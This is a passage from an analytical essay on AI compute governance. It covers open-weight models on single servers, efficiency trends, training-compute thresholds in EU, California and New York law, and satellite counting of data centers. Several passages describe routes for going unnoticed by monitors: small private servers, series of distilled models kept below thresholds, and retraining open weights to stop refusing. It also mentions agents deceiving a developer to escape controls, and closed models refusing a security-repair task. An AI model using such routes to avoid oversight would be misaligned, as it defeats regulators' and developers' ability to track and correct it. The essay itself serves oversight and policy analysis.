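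Astra's first public results, in August, have the same ambiguity. OpenAI announced ten results and said that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at Sol's prices (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). That sounds like a total, but Willison (2026) took it to mean up to $2,000 per problem, and noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it spent money on without solving.

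Leaving out failures can change a cost estimate by more than several years of falling prices would. Astra's successful attempts at Bloom's problems cost a few hundred dollars each, but the whole effort cost $44,000 per problem solved. OpenAI disclosed more about failures in its October release. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model received roughly 4,000 problems and produced 372 families of related results. If each failure also took three hours, the average family took about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The total including failures matters for compute monitoring because failed attempts also use chips.

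Researchers also disagree about how much clever organisation of agents saves. AlphaProof Nexus coordinates several agents that search in parallel. When DeepMind gave the nine solved problems to a simpler agent that only alternated between writing proofs and checking them, it solved all nine but cost more on the hardest. Epoch AI's earlier tests on a different set of conjectures found that subagents and a library of papers made no difference to the score. If DeepMind's result is the better guide to hard problems, software can lower the cost of quality without new chips or a new model.

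The compute used to prove the Riemann hypothesis is unknown. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) argues, plausibly, that an individual subscriber could not have done it, but also says that Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much of Anthropic's hardware he used. The proof has 17 million lines. At a guess of 15 tokens per line, writing it out once would take about 150 H100-hours at 460 tokens per second. If the search took 10,000 times as many tokens as the finished proof, it would have occupied Anthropic's end-2025 fleet for about an hour and twenty minutes.

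## Quality on a single server: open-weight models

A hard problem may take a lot of inference, but the model working on it could still fit on one server. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the smallest server that could run GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI doesn't publish its models' sizes. The calculation is possible for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is a good example. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives its size as 1.05 trillion parameters, with 49 to 52 billion active for each token. Training took about two months on 3,800 Nvidia chips. Anyone has been able to download the model since October 29, 2026. Lautier explains in *Mistral Large 4* that the licence lets people use and modify the weights freely, but only those who resell access need Mistral's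 agreement.

### The smallest server

At exactly 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 525 gigabytes, which fits in the 640 gigabytes of memory on a server with eight H100s. Real 4-bit files are larger because they also store scaling factors for small blocks of parameters, and engineers usually keep the most sensitive layers at higher precision. Unsloth, a company that compresses models for private use, lists a 4-bit file of 605 gigabytes in its guide *Mistral Large 4*. That leaves only 35 gigabytes for KV caches and everything else. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral's own compressed version needs four of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 chips.

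Stronger compression lowers the minimum further:

| Unsloth's version | File size | Agreement with the full model | H100s for the recommended memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 605 GB | 97.8% | 8 |
| 3-bit | 493 GB | 96.6% | 7 |
| 2-bit | 378 GB | 95.6% | 5 |
| 1-bit | 233 GB | 90.6% | 4 |

Agreement is how often the compressed model and the full one rank the same next token first. A disagreement may be harmless, since two words may do equally well, but the 1-bit version has thousands of chances to go wrong in a long argument. Unsloth ran these tests itself, and they don't measure how many hard problems the compressed versions can still solve. The 1-bit file should also fit on a Mac Studio with 256 gigabytes of memory, or on two of Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computers. Lautier's headline that no Mac can run the model is true only of the official version.

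Memory bandwidth sets the maximum speed. To write one token for one instance, the chips have to read only the active parameters, which take 26 gigabytes at 4 bits. Eight H100s can read about 26.4 terabytes per second between them, so the limit is

$$\frac{8 \times 3.3 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes per second}}{52 \times 10^{9} \times 0.5\ \text{bytes per token}} \approx 1{,}000\ \text{tokens per second}$$

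In practice the model is much slower, mainly because the chips wait for one another. If they spent 9.6 milliseconds per token waiting, as Erdil's figures imply for a model with 80 layers, Mistral Large 4 would write about 94 tokens per second. The chips also read the KV cache, and when software places each expert on a single chip, some chips sit idle while others read.

Older chips also benefit less from compression. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a guide to running the previous model, says that on H100s the 4-bit version saves memory but runs no faster than the 8-bit one. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measured 116 tokens per second for Mistral Large 4 on Mistral's own service, which uses newer chips. A private server can probably run it at about that speed.

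At 1.1 kilowatts per H100, the server draws about 9 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric car charging at home. A desktop computer running the 1-bit version would draw well under 1 kilowatt.

Running one instance this way wastes most of the hardware. At $2 an hour for each H100, the server costs $16 an hour. Mistral serves many users in one batch and charges $2.10 per million output tokens, so the same 100 tokens per second would cost about 76 cents an hour. NVIDIA claims more than 5 million tokens per second per megawatt for the previous model on its GB200 system, with each user getting 40 tokens per second. A single instance on eight H100s gets about 11,000 tokens per second per megawatt. Some of that difference comes from the newer chips, but most is due to batching. The extra money buys privacy, because a private server leaves no usage record at Mistral.

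### How good the downloadable models are

Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an Intelligence Index. Tom's Hardware listed these scores in October, before Mistral had finished training its model. The last column assumes exactly 4 bits per parameter and leaves little room for caches, so real requirements are somewhat higher.

| Model | Index score | Parameters, total and active | Minimum H100s |
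|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 46 | 1.0 trillion, 42 billion | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 45 | 753 billion, 40 billion | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 44 | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion | 18 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42 | 320 billion, 18 billion | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39 | 552 billion, 16 billion | 4 |
| Mistral Large 4 Preview | 38 | 1.05 trillion, 49–52 billion | 7 |

GLM-5.3-Flash beats Mistral Large 4 with less than a third of the parameters, so Mistral Large 4 is not the best model that fits on one server. Kimi K3 needs more than three times as many chips as GLM-5.3 but scores slightly lower. Both comparisons show that a model's minimum footprint is a poor guide to its quality.

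The final version of Mistral Large 4 is better, but measurements differ on how much. Mistral calls it the best open-weight model for coding and cites FrontierCode 2.0, a test of whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's changes. In Mistral's comparison, its model scores 19.7 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 19.3 percent. But Artificial Analysis reports a score of 28 percent on the same test for an October version of the DeepSeek model at its highest reasoning setting.

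Open models look weaker on tests that developers have not seen. On October 28, Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its index, in which 60 percent of the score comes from private questions or hidden answers. 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, reports that this widened the gap between the best open model and the leader from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, although its developer, Moonshot, had only promised to publish the weights by November 4. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which people could already download, scored 32, while Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 36.

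Some developers may have trained on public test questions, deliberately or not, and so done worse on private ones. But version 5 also gives more weight to long practical tasks, so its results don't prove this. The leaders have since moved further ahead. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 65.

Ordinary users notice much less difference. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) gives the results of blind votes between models' answers up to November 29. Kimi K3 had a rating of 1488, and the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1527. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point difference means voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56 percent of the time. Many of users' questions are too easy to reveal differences between the best models.

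For a monitor, the delay is more useful than the gap in points. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months, so an ability that first appears in a closed model should be downloadable about four months later. If progress speeds up, the gap in points can grow while the delay stays the same. The version 5 results suggest that the delay may be longer than four months for difficult, unfamiliar work. The 68 Erdős problems would be a good test of this, but Epoch AI's published comparison covers only closed models.

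A thief who copied a closed model's weights would not have to wait for an open model to match it. An open model may also be more useful than a better closed one if the closed model refuses to help. On a test of finding, reproducing and repairing security flaws in real software, Mistral Large 4 scored 79 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero. Mistral says the two closed models scored so low because they refuse the task. It also says Mistral Large 4 refuses 96.6 percent of malicious requests in tests, but anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

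### How fast the requirements fall

Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less training compute each year. Researchers disagree widely about how much less.

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well halves about every eight months, a nearly threefold fall each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), by Ho and a different group of colleagues, combined many tests into one scale of ability and found a faster fall, though one broadly consistent with earlier work. The same month, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on international limits to AI, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

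In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT argue that algorithms have improved more slowly, at least for small models. By an earlier estimate, algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed important improvements from small models one at a time to measure each one's contribution. Together with improvements from other studies, these accounted for less than a hundredfold gain, or about 1.5 times a year. Most of the rest came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with the amount of compute. Developers with little compute therefore gained much less from this progress than those with a lot.

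These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Test scores reflect the later stages of training, which improve reasoning and tool use, but text prediction hardly does. Test scores also rise when developers train for the tests. MIRI's figure is about catching up, which is easier than leading because a developer can train a small model on a large model's answers. The small model's compute total doesn't include the compute used to train the large one.

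These figures are all for training compute, but the minimum footprint depends on the model's size. If developers keep training tokens in proportion to parameters, training compute grows with the square of the model's size, so a ninefold fall in training compute shrinks the model only threefold. The next table applies this rule to a 525-gigabyte model and estimates when a model of equal ability would fit in 16 gigabytes, the amount of memory on many gaming graphics cards.

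| Yearly fall in training compute | Yearly fall in model size | Time from 525 GB to 16 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 17 years |
| 3 times | 1.7 times | 6.4 years |
| 60 times | 7.7 times | 1.7 years |

The range is too wide for planning. The rule is also rough, because developers often train small models on far more text than this proportion implies, which makes the models smaller still. Small models may also lose rare knowledge that tests don't cover. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues instead studied the cost of using models. The price of a given test score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. They attributed about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition.

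### What the brain suggests

Some researchers think the eventual minimum is far below today's models, and their main evidence is the human brain. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith examined how much computing would match it in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*

One of Carlsmith's methods starts from the 10^13 to 10^15 signals that cross the brain's synapses each second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the useful effect of each signal, reproducing the brain's work takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Another method starts from the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right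 software, and that matching it is unlikely to take more than 10^21.

If Carlsmith's central figure is right, one H100 has enough computing power for a human mind. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, also expects the compute requirements to be very low. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that superhuman AI will probably come from a new kind of learning algorithm, closer to the brain's, rather than from larger language models. He thinks the cortex uses a fairly simple, general learning method that a program could use without simulating every neuron. If he is right, a small group that found the algorithm could create a superhuman mind without a large training run, perhaps on hardware that fits in a basement.

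The brain shows that intelligence can run on 20 watts, but it is weaker evidence of how many chips would be enough. The first method alone gives a range of a hundredth of an H100 to a hundred H100s. At 10^21 FLOP per second, one mind would need a million H100s. These counts also ignore memory. If each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses needed 4 bits, storing them would take 50 terabytes, or 625 H100s. Much of that storage may be redundant, or hold memories that a superhuman AI could do without, but nobody knows how much.

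Language models only partly support the case for small compute requirements. Mistral Large 4 can write programs and find security flaws, and at 100 tokens per second it performs about 10^13 FLOP per second, a hundredth of Carlsmith's central figure. But it can't do everything a person can, and the remaining abilities might need more compute.

Size also still helps current models. GLM-5.3 has more than twice as many parameters as GLM-5.3-Flash and scores three points higher. The comparison between model families is less clear, because Kimi K3 is much larger than either but scores between them. Training compute has grown enormously as models have improved, and nobody has yet found the alternative algorithm Byrnes expects. On present evidence, the first system with a broad quality advantage is more likely to come from a large developer, with smaller versions following later. Discovering an algorithm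 like Byrnes's would reverse that order, with almost no warning from compute.

### What one server can do, and who would notice

Speed limits how much even a brilliant instance can do. At 100 tokens per second, it would take seven and a half hours to write 2.7 million tokens, Epoch AI's median estimate for a human workday. Running 24 hours a day, it would do the work of about three people. To achieve more than three people could, it would need much better ideas than theirs. A server with spare memory can run more instances, but they may duplicate one another's work.

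The instance also needs a way to act. To design a better chip, it needs simulation software and eventually a factory. To test a theory in biology, it needs a laboratory or people willing to do the experiments. Breaking into computers or persuading someone to send money takes only an internet connection, so these are the more worrying uses of a small private system.

A monitor has almost no chance of finding the server by its size. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's 12 to 16 million H100e at the end of 2025. The rest would fill at least 750,000 servers of eight H100s, many of them used for smaller AI companies, cloud customers or social media recommendation systems. A 9-kilowatt load doesn't stand out on an electricity bill either. A complete chip registry could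 list the server and its owner, but it wouldn't show whether the server was recommending videos or running a superhuman mind.

The best time to find such a system is before its weights are published. While a model trains on thousands of chips for months, outsiders can see the data center, evaluators can test early versions, and the developer can withhold the weights if the tests go badly. After publication, nobody can recall the copies, and Unsloth's 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 fits on a one-terabyte drive.

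The next chance to detect the system comes when it acts. A company under attack may find traces in its network, and a bank may notice unusual payments. Investigators would then have to work back to the server, which its owner may have moved or switched off. If the system only advises its owner, there may be nothing to notice until the owner acts on the advice.

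## Training-compute thresholds in law

Several laws try to identify powerful models while they are still in training. Each law sets a number of computing operations, and a developer whose training run exceeds it takes on extra duties, mostly to assess risks, protect the model and report to the authorities. None of these laws forbids a training run because of its size.

### The laws and their numbers

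The European Union's AI Act has the lowest threshold for powerful models, at 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a model above it is about as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses a "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer can try to show that the model is less capable than presumed. The Commission can also impose the same duties on a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

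California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. The archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains a model above that threshold, or starts to, must publish basic facts about it on release and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers who, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

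New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version adopts California's definition of the models it covers. The original version also required that the model's compute cost more than $100 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments dropped this condition, along with a rule that covered any model distilled from a frontier model, meaning one trained on the frontier model's outputs.

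| Law | Threshold | Revenue test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | none | fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | $500 million for the heavier duties | enacted September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | $500 million for the heavier duties | effective January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | none | revoked |

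The Biden administration's order required companies to report on models above the threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments might regulate models in use, lists the order as revoked.

### What counts as training compute

Developers can train a new model on the best output of an existing one. Laws differ on whether the inference that produced this output counts toward the threshold.

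In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) asks developers to count the compute used to generate synthetic training data toward the EU's training-compute thresholds, unless the data is public. This includes data they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers can leave out the compute used to test the finished model, to run failed experiments, and to train any "parent" model whose outputs the new model learned from.

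SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. That arguably includes the inference used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, but the law doesn't mention training data that a different model wrote beforehand.

For example, suppose a large model with 100 billion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens, and its developer keeps the best trillion. The developer then adds 9 trillion tokens of ordinary text and trains a smaller model, with 20 billion active parameters, on the combined text.

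| Item | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the synthetic data | 2 × 100 billion × 10 trillion | 2 × 10^24 |
| Training the smaller model | 6 × 20 billion × 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Total under the EU guidelines | | 3.2 × 10^24 |

The total is less than a third of the EU threshold and about a thirtieth of California's. The large parent model's training doesn't count toward it, even if that took more than 10^26 FLOP. New York's original rule on distillation would have covered the smaller model if its parent was a frontier model. The amendments removed that rule, which was the one provision aimed directly at small models that get their quality from large ones.

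### The footprint of a training run

The Commission's guidelines give a formula for estimating training compute from hardware:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

*N* is the number of chips, *L* the length of the run in seconds, *H* the peak speed of each chip and *U* the share of that peak the chips reach. At 40 percent of its peak, an H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times California's threshold, would take 100,000 H100s about 145 days. The next table gives the hardware needed for 100-day runs, assuming each chip draws 1.1 kilowatts and rents for $2 an hour.

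| Training compute | H100s for 100 days | Power | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.3 MW | $1.4 million |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | 2,900 | 3 MW | $14 million |
| 10^26 FLOP (California, New York) | 29,000 | 32 MW | $140 million |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 145,000 | 160 MW | $690 million |

Running the finished model takes far less hardware than training it. Suppose the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run produces a model with 4 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each. The weights take up 2 terabytes, which fits on four servers with 32 H100s in total. Those servers draw about 35 kilowatts. The training run drew 110 megawatts, over 3,000 times as much, for almost five months. Training also happens before anyone can use the model or copy its weights. If a brilliant model comes from a run of this kind, its quality is easiest to detect during training.

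A run just over the EU threshold is much harder to notice. Its 2,900 chips would make up less than 0.2 percent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, so nobody outside the company could pick it out. The EU relies on the developer to report it. Because developers allocate chips well before a large run, the Commission expects them to estimate the run's total compute in advance and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the run will cross the threshold.

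Even with good information, outsiders may not be able to tell whether a training run near the threshold crossed it. Mistral Large 4 trained on 3,800 Nvidia chips for about two months. If these were H100s running at 40 percent of their peak, the run took about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold of 10^25. If they were newer chips that were twice as fast, it took 1.6 × 10^25. The Commission also accepts estimates that are off by up to 30 percent, so a developer could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 for a run that took slightly more than 10^25.

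Lower numerical precision makes the chip count an even less reliable guide. The Commission counts operations equally at any precision, and an H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. A run that used 8-bit arithmetic throughout could therefore cross the threshold with about half the number of chips shown in the table.

### Models that stay inside the company

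Judging by Anthropic's 30,000 research agents, a developer may get a great deal of use from a model without releasing it. The EU imposes duties on companies that place a model on the European market. The Commission's guidelines extend these duties to some internal use, including use that is essential for providing a product or service to others and use that affects people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that handles a company's customer service would probably be covered.

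A model that only helps to design its successor is harder to classify. The Commission could argue that such research is essential to the company's future products, while the company could answer that no customer depends on it yet. The guidelines don't settle this. They also aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give the final interpretation.

California's law, SB 53, is clearer. A developer above the revenue threshold must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also review its safeguards before deciding to use a model extensively inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its internal risk assessments.

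The revenue test leaves a gap. A start-up with wealthy investors could spend $140 million on a training run of 10^26 FLOP before it had sold anything. It would have to report critical incidents, but it would not have to assess the risks of using its model internally.

SB 53 also doesn't require anyone to report how many instances are running. Coordination among agents doesn't in itself count as a critical safety incident under the law, even if 1,200 of them take part, as happened at OpenAI in July. It could count as one if, for example, the agents deceived the developer to escape its controls in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

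New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. As written, this includes a model its developer never releases.

### Ord's argument about inference

Toby Ord argued in February 2025 that inference scaling could derail the use of training-compute thresholds. His revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, concludes only that thresholds may need adjusting. Ord separates inference for users from inference during training because they cause different problems.

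Extra inference during use can make up for a smaller training run. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP matches one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times as much inference. The smaller model stays below every threshold in the table of laws, and regulators can't tell from its training what it can do with a lot of inference. Someone who cares about only a few tasks, such as designing a weapon, could use this much inference on each.

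Inference is also easier to spread over many sites than training. If developers moved most of their new compute from training to inference, they would have less need for enormous single data centers, and governments would find it harder to track new models by watching the largest sites.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested the argument against published results for many models. He found that extra tokens bring smaller and smaller gains and eventually none, and that models with more training score higher at every token budget. He did the work on a fellowship with MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which has proposed a treaty that relies on training-compute thresholds, though his conclusions are not necessarily MIRI's.

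Ruiloba Portilla also estimated how much inference replaces a given amount of training. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70 percent. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. He concludes that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as many tokens, although these counts differ by a factor of only 14.

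Going from 10^24 to 10^27 takes three such steps. The smaller model would need about 3,000 times as many tokens at 14 times per step, or about 16,000 times as many at 25 times per step. Ord's figure of 10,000 is in that range, so he and Ruiloba Portilla largely agree on the exchange rate but disagree about how far it holds. Ord accepts that current methods reach a plateau but expects developers to keep raising it, while Ruiloba Portilla thinks training compute limits how high it can go.

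His data support his view for now, but only for some kinds of work. They come mostly from science and mathematics tests and don't cover repeated attempts with a checker such as Lean. Newer models' scores also generally peak at a higher number of tokens, which fits Ord's expectation.

Counting tokens instead of FLOP also understates how well inference can substitute for training. If a tenfold difference in training compute comes equally from model size and data, the smaller model has about a third as many parameters, so it uses about a third as much compute per token. Fourteen times as many tokens would then take only about 4.5 times as much compute.

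Small models seem to fall behind on harder work. Ruiloba Portilla compared OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models, the larger of which took nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more. If this pattern is general, inference can replace training least well on the difficult problems where a quality advantage would matter most.

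### When inference feeds the next model

Inference during training poses a different problem. Ord describes a loop in which a developer trains each new model on answers that the previous model produced with heavy inference. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. Its neural network suggested moves, a search that ran the network thousands of times found better ones, and DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's moves. After 40 days of training, the network alone played at a professional level, with a rating of 3,055. With the search, it reached 5,185, far above any human player.

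It's unclear whether this would work as well for language models, because most subjects don't have a winner and a loser. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no developer had yet managed it. Ruiloba Portilla couldn't observe such a loop in his data, but he thinks the conditions are in place because inference has become cheap. He therefore regards this part of Ord's argument as an open challenge to thresholds.

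The EU rules count much of this compute. If a developer keeps training the same weights, the total grows with every round and eventually passes 10^25 FLOP. But a developer could start each round with a fresh model that learns from the last one's outputs. Ten rounds of the 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP in the earlier example would take 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, yet no single model would reach the threshold, because each parent's compute isn't counted toward the next model's total. The Commission interprets "model" broadly, so it might treat the whole series as one model, but the guidelines don't say so.

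Ord worries more about secrecy than about how compute is counted. He argues that even if the training compute is over the threshold, EU oversight begins only when the model goes on the market, so a company could make its best models much more intelligent without any outsider knowing. This overstates the gap for a model the company intends to sell, since the Commission expects notice before training, but Ord may be right about a model the company uses only internally. He suggests requiring companies to disclose what their systems can do now and how they plan to improve them.

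### Other routes below the threshold

Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified several ways for a developer to reach frontier abilities without crossing a training-compute threshold. Besides using more inference, the developer can fine-tune an existing model, reuse parts of one, or expand a small model into a larger one.

Under the EU guidelines, a developer who builds on existing weights must count the compute used to train them. However, a company that modifies another developer's model usually becomes responsible for the result only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a third is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, and almost nobody who fine-tunes a model would use that much. SB 53 counts the compute a developer uses for fine-tuning and other material modifications to an earlier model.

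None of the laws counts the inference a model uses after release, so no amount of use by customers can push a model over a legal threshold. The EU does take some inference into account. It counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, and, as Ord points out, its code of practice for the most advanced models requires developers to consider inference. Ansari therefore goes too far in saying that none of the existing thresholds covers inference.

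### A filter for quality alone

Defenders of thresholds usually say they are only a first filter, which regulators use to decide where to look. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for ability but prefers it because developers can estimate it easily and before the model exists. Ord agrees that thresholds can remain useful, since the most capable models will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute, and these models also benefit from extra inference. Ansari similarly considers thresholds necessary but not sufficient.

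The defense is convincing for a quality advantage that comes from a very large training run. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has to do some testing and paperwork, and in the EU can contest the result. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is more serious, and becomes more likely as training grows more efficient. Published estimates suggest that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 1.5 to 60 each year. At those rates, a model that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train today could be matched by one below the EU threshold in one to ten years. The Commission can designate smaller models, but that helps only if it learns what they can do.

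Training-compute thresholds don't detect the other two advantages, speed and numbers. GPT-5.6 Sol has the same training compute whether it writes 54 tokens per second or 750. The hypothetical model in the first section took 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, well below both thresholds, and its developer could run 1.25 million instances on 100,000 chips without crossing either one.

Recent proposals would broaden oversight. Ord suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose later training prepares them for heavy inference. This would cover developers with only a few hundred chips but would make the rules more complicated. He also suggests judging models by what they can do with a large inference budget. The EU could do this under its existing power to designate models, but California would have to change its law. Ruiloba Portilla recommends that thresholds include a margin for possible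 gains from inference. Ansari looks beyond thresholds to twenty ways of overseeing models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that companies already operate, but none would work against a state that ran the model itself.

Legislators have so far turned to revenue instead. New York's March 2026 amendments replaced a test based on a developer's spending on compute with California's $500 million revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes this change as narrowing the group with the heavier duties. Revenue is also the closest these laws come to measuring the number of digital workers. At $10 per million output tokens, $500 million buys about 50 trillion tokens a year, enough for roughly 50,000 digital workers at Epoch AI's median. But a collective of agents that works only for its developer brings in no revenue, so the test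 misses it.

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions. It has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A criterion based on inference compute would do badly on both counts, because a developer can't know in advance how heavily people will use a model, and outsiders can't see how much compute it uses.

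## Counting chips and data centers from outside

Legal thresholds depend mostly on what developers report about themselves. An observer who doesn't trust those reports, or never receives them, can still count chips, because large numbers of chips need buildings, electricity and money. Epoch AI publishes estimates of how much computing power each large site contains and, separately, how much each leading developer uses.

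### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports and social media, then looks for them in satellite images. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Diesel generators pollute the air, so the owner normally needs an air quality permit, which gives the number of generators and the capacity of each.

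A data center's power can be estimated from its cooling equipment because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and uses it to estimate a unit's cooling capacity from its type, size and fans. One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model puts their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Epoch AI has been able to check its estimates against a known cooling capacity in only two cases, and both estimates were nearly perfect. Its estimates of the power available for computing at a site are less exact. It expects 80 percent of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but mistaking the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. When it treated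 air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin as cooling towers, the result was an impossible 1.5 gigawatts.

The next step converts power into chips:

$$\text{number of chips} = \frac{P}{1.14\,s}$$

Here *P* is the IT power, which is the electricity used by the computing equipment but not the cooling, and *s* is the server power per chip. The factor of 1.14 allows for other computing equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each, so the formula gives about 67,000 H100s for 100 megawatts of IT power. Newer chips do more with the same electricity. At the ratio of compute to power that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, 100 megawatts supplies about 118,000 H100e. The observer therefore has to know which chips are inside, and Epoch AI often infers this from what the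 owner has recently bought.

This matters more as owners replace old chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 199,000 H100e and 237 megawatts of IT power, and projects 904,000 H100e and 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. The site would then have about 4.5 times as much compute but only about 1.7 times as much power.

Which site is the largest also depends on the measure. In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, as the largest by IT power, at 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), had less power, at 946 megawatts, but the most compute, at 1.11 million H100e.

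The method also works outside the United States. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a study that put a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, or roughly 78,000 H100e. But the 96 sites Epoch AI covers contain only an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. Many sites below 100 megawatts are missing. A few large buildings are also hard to measure, because Amazon's standard design can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips with no obvious cooling fans outside.

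### Who uses the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so a list of buildings and owners doesn't show how much compute they have. In September 2026, Epoch AI launched its AI Chip Users explorer to estimate this for five developers, using power disclosures, financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own site data. Its earlier notes on the same companies show how uneven the evidence is:

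| Developer | H100e, December 2025 | 90 percent interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 million | 1.251–2.185 million | its own disclosure of power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.583 million | 1.008–2.549 million | Google's total, less other uses |
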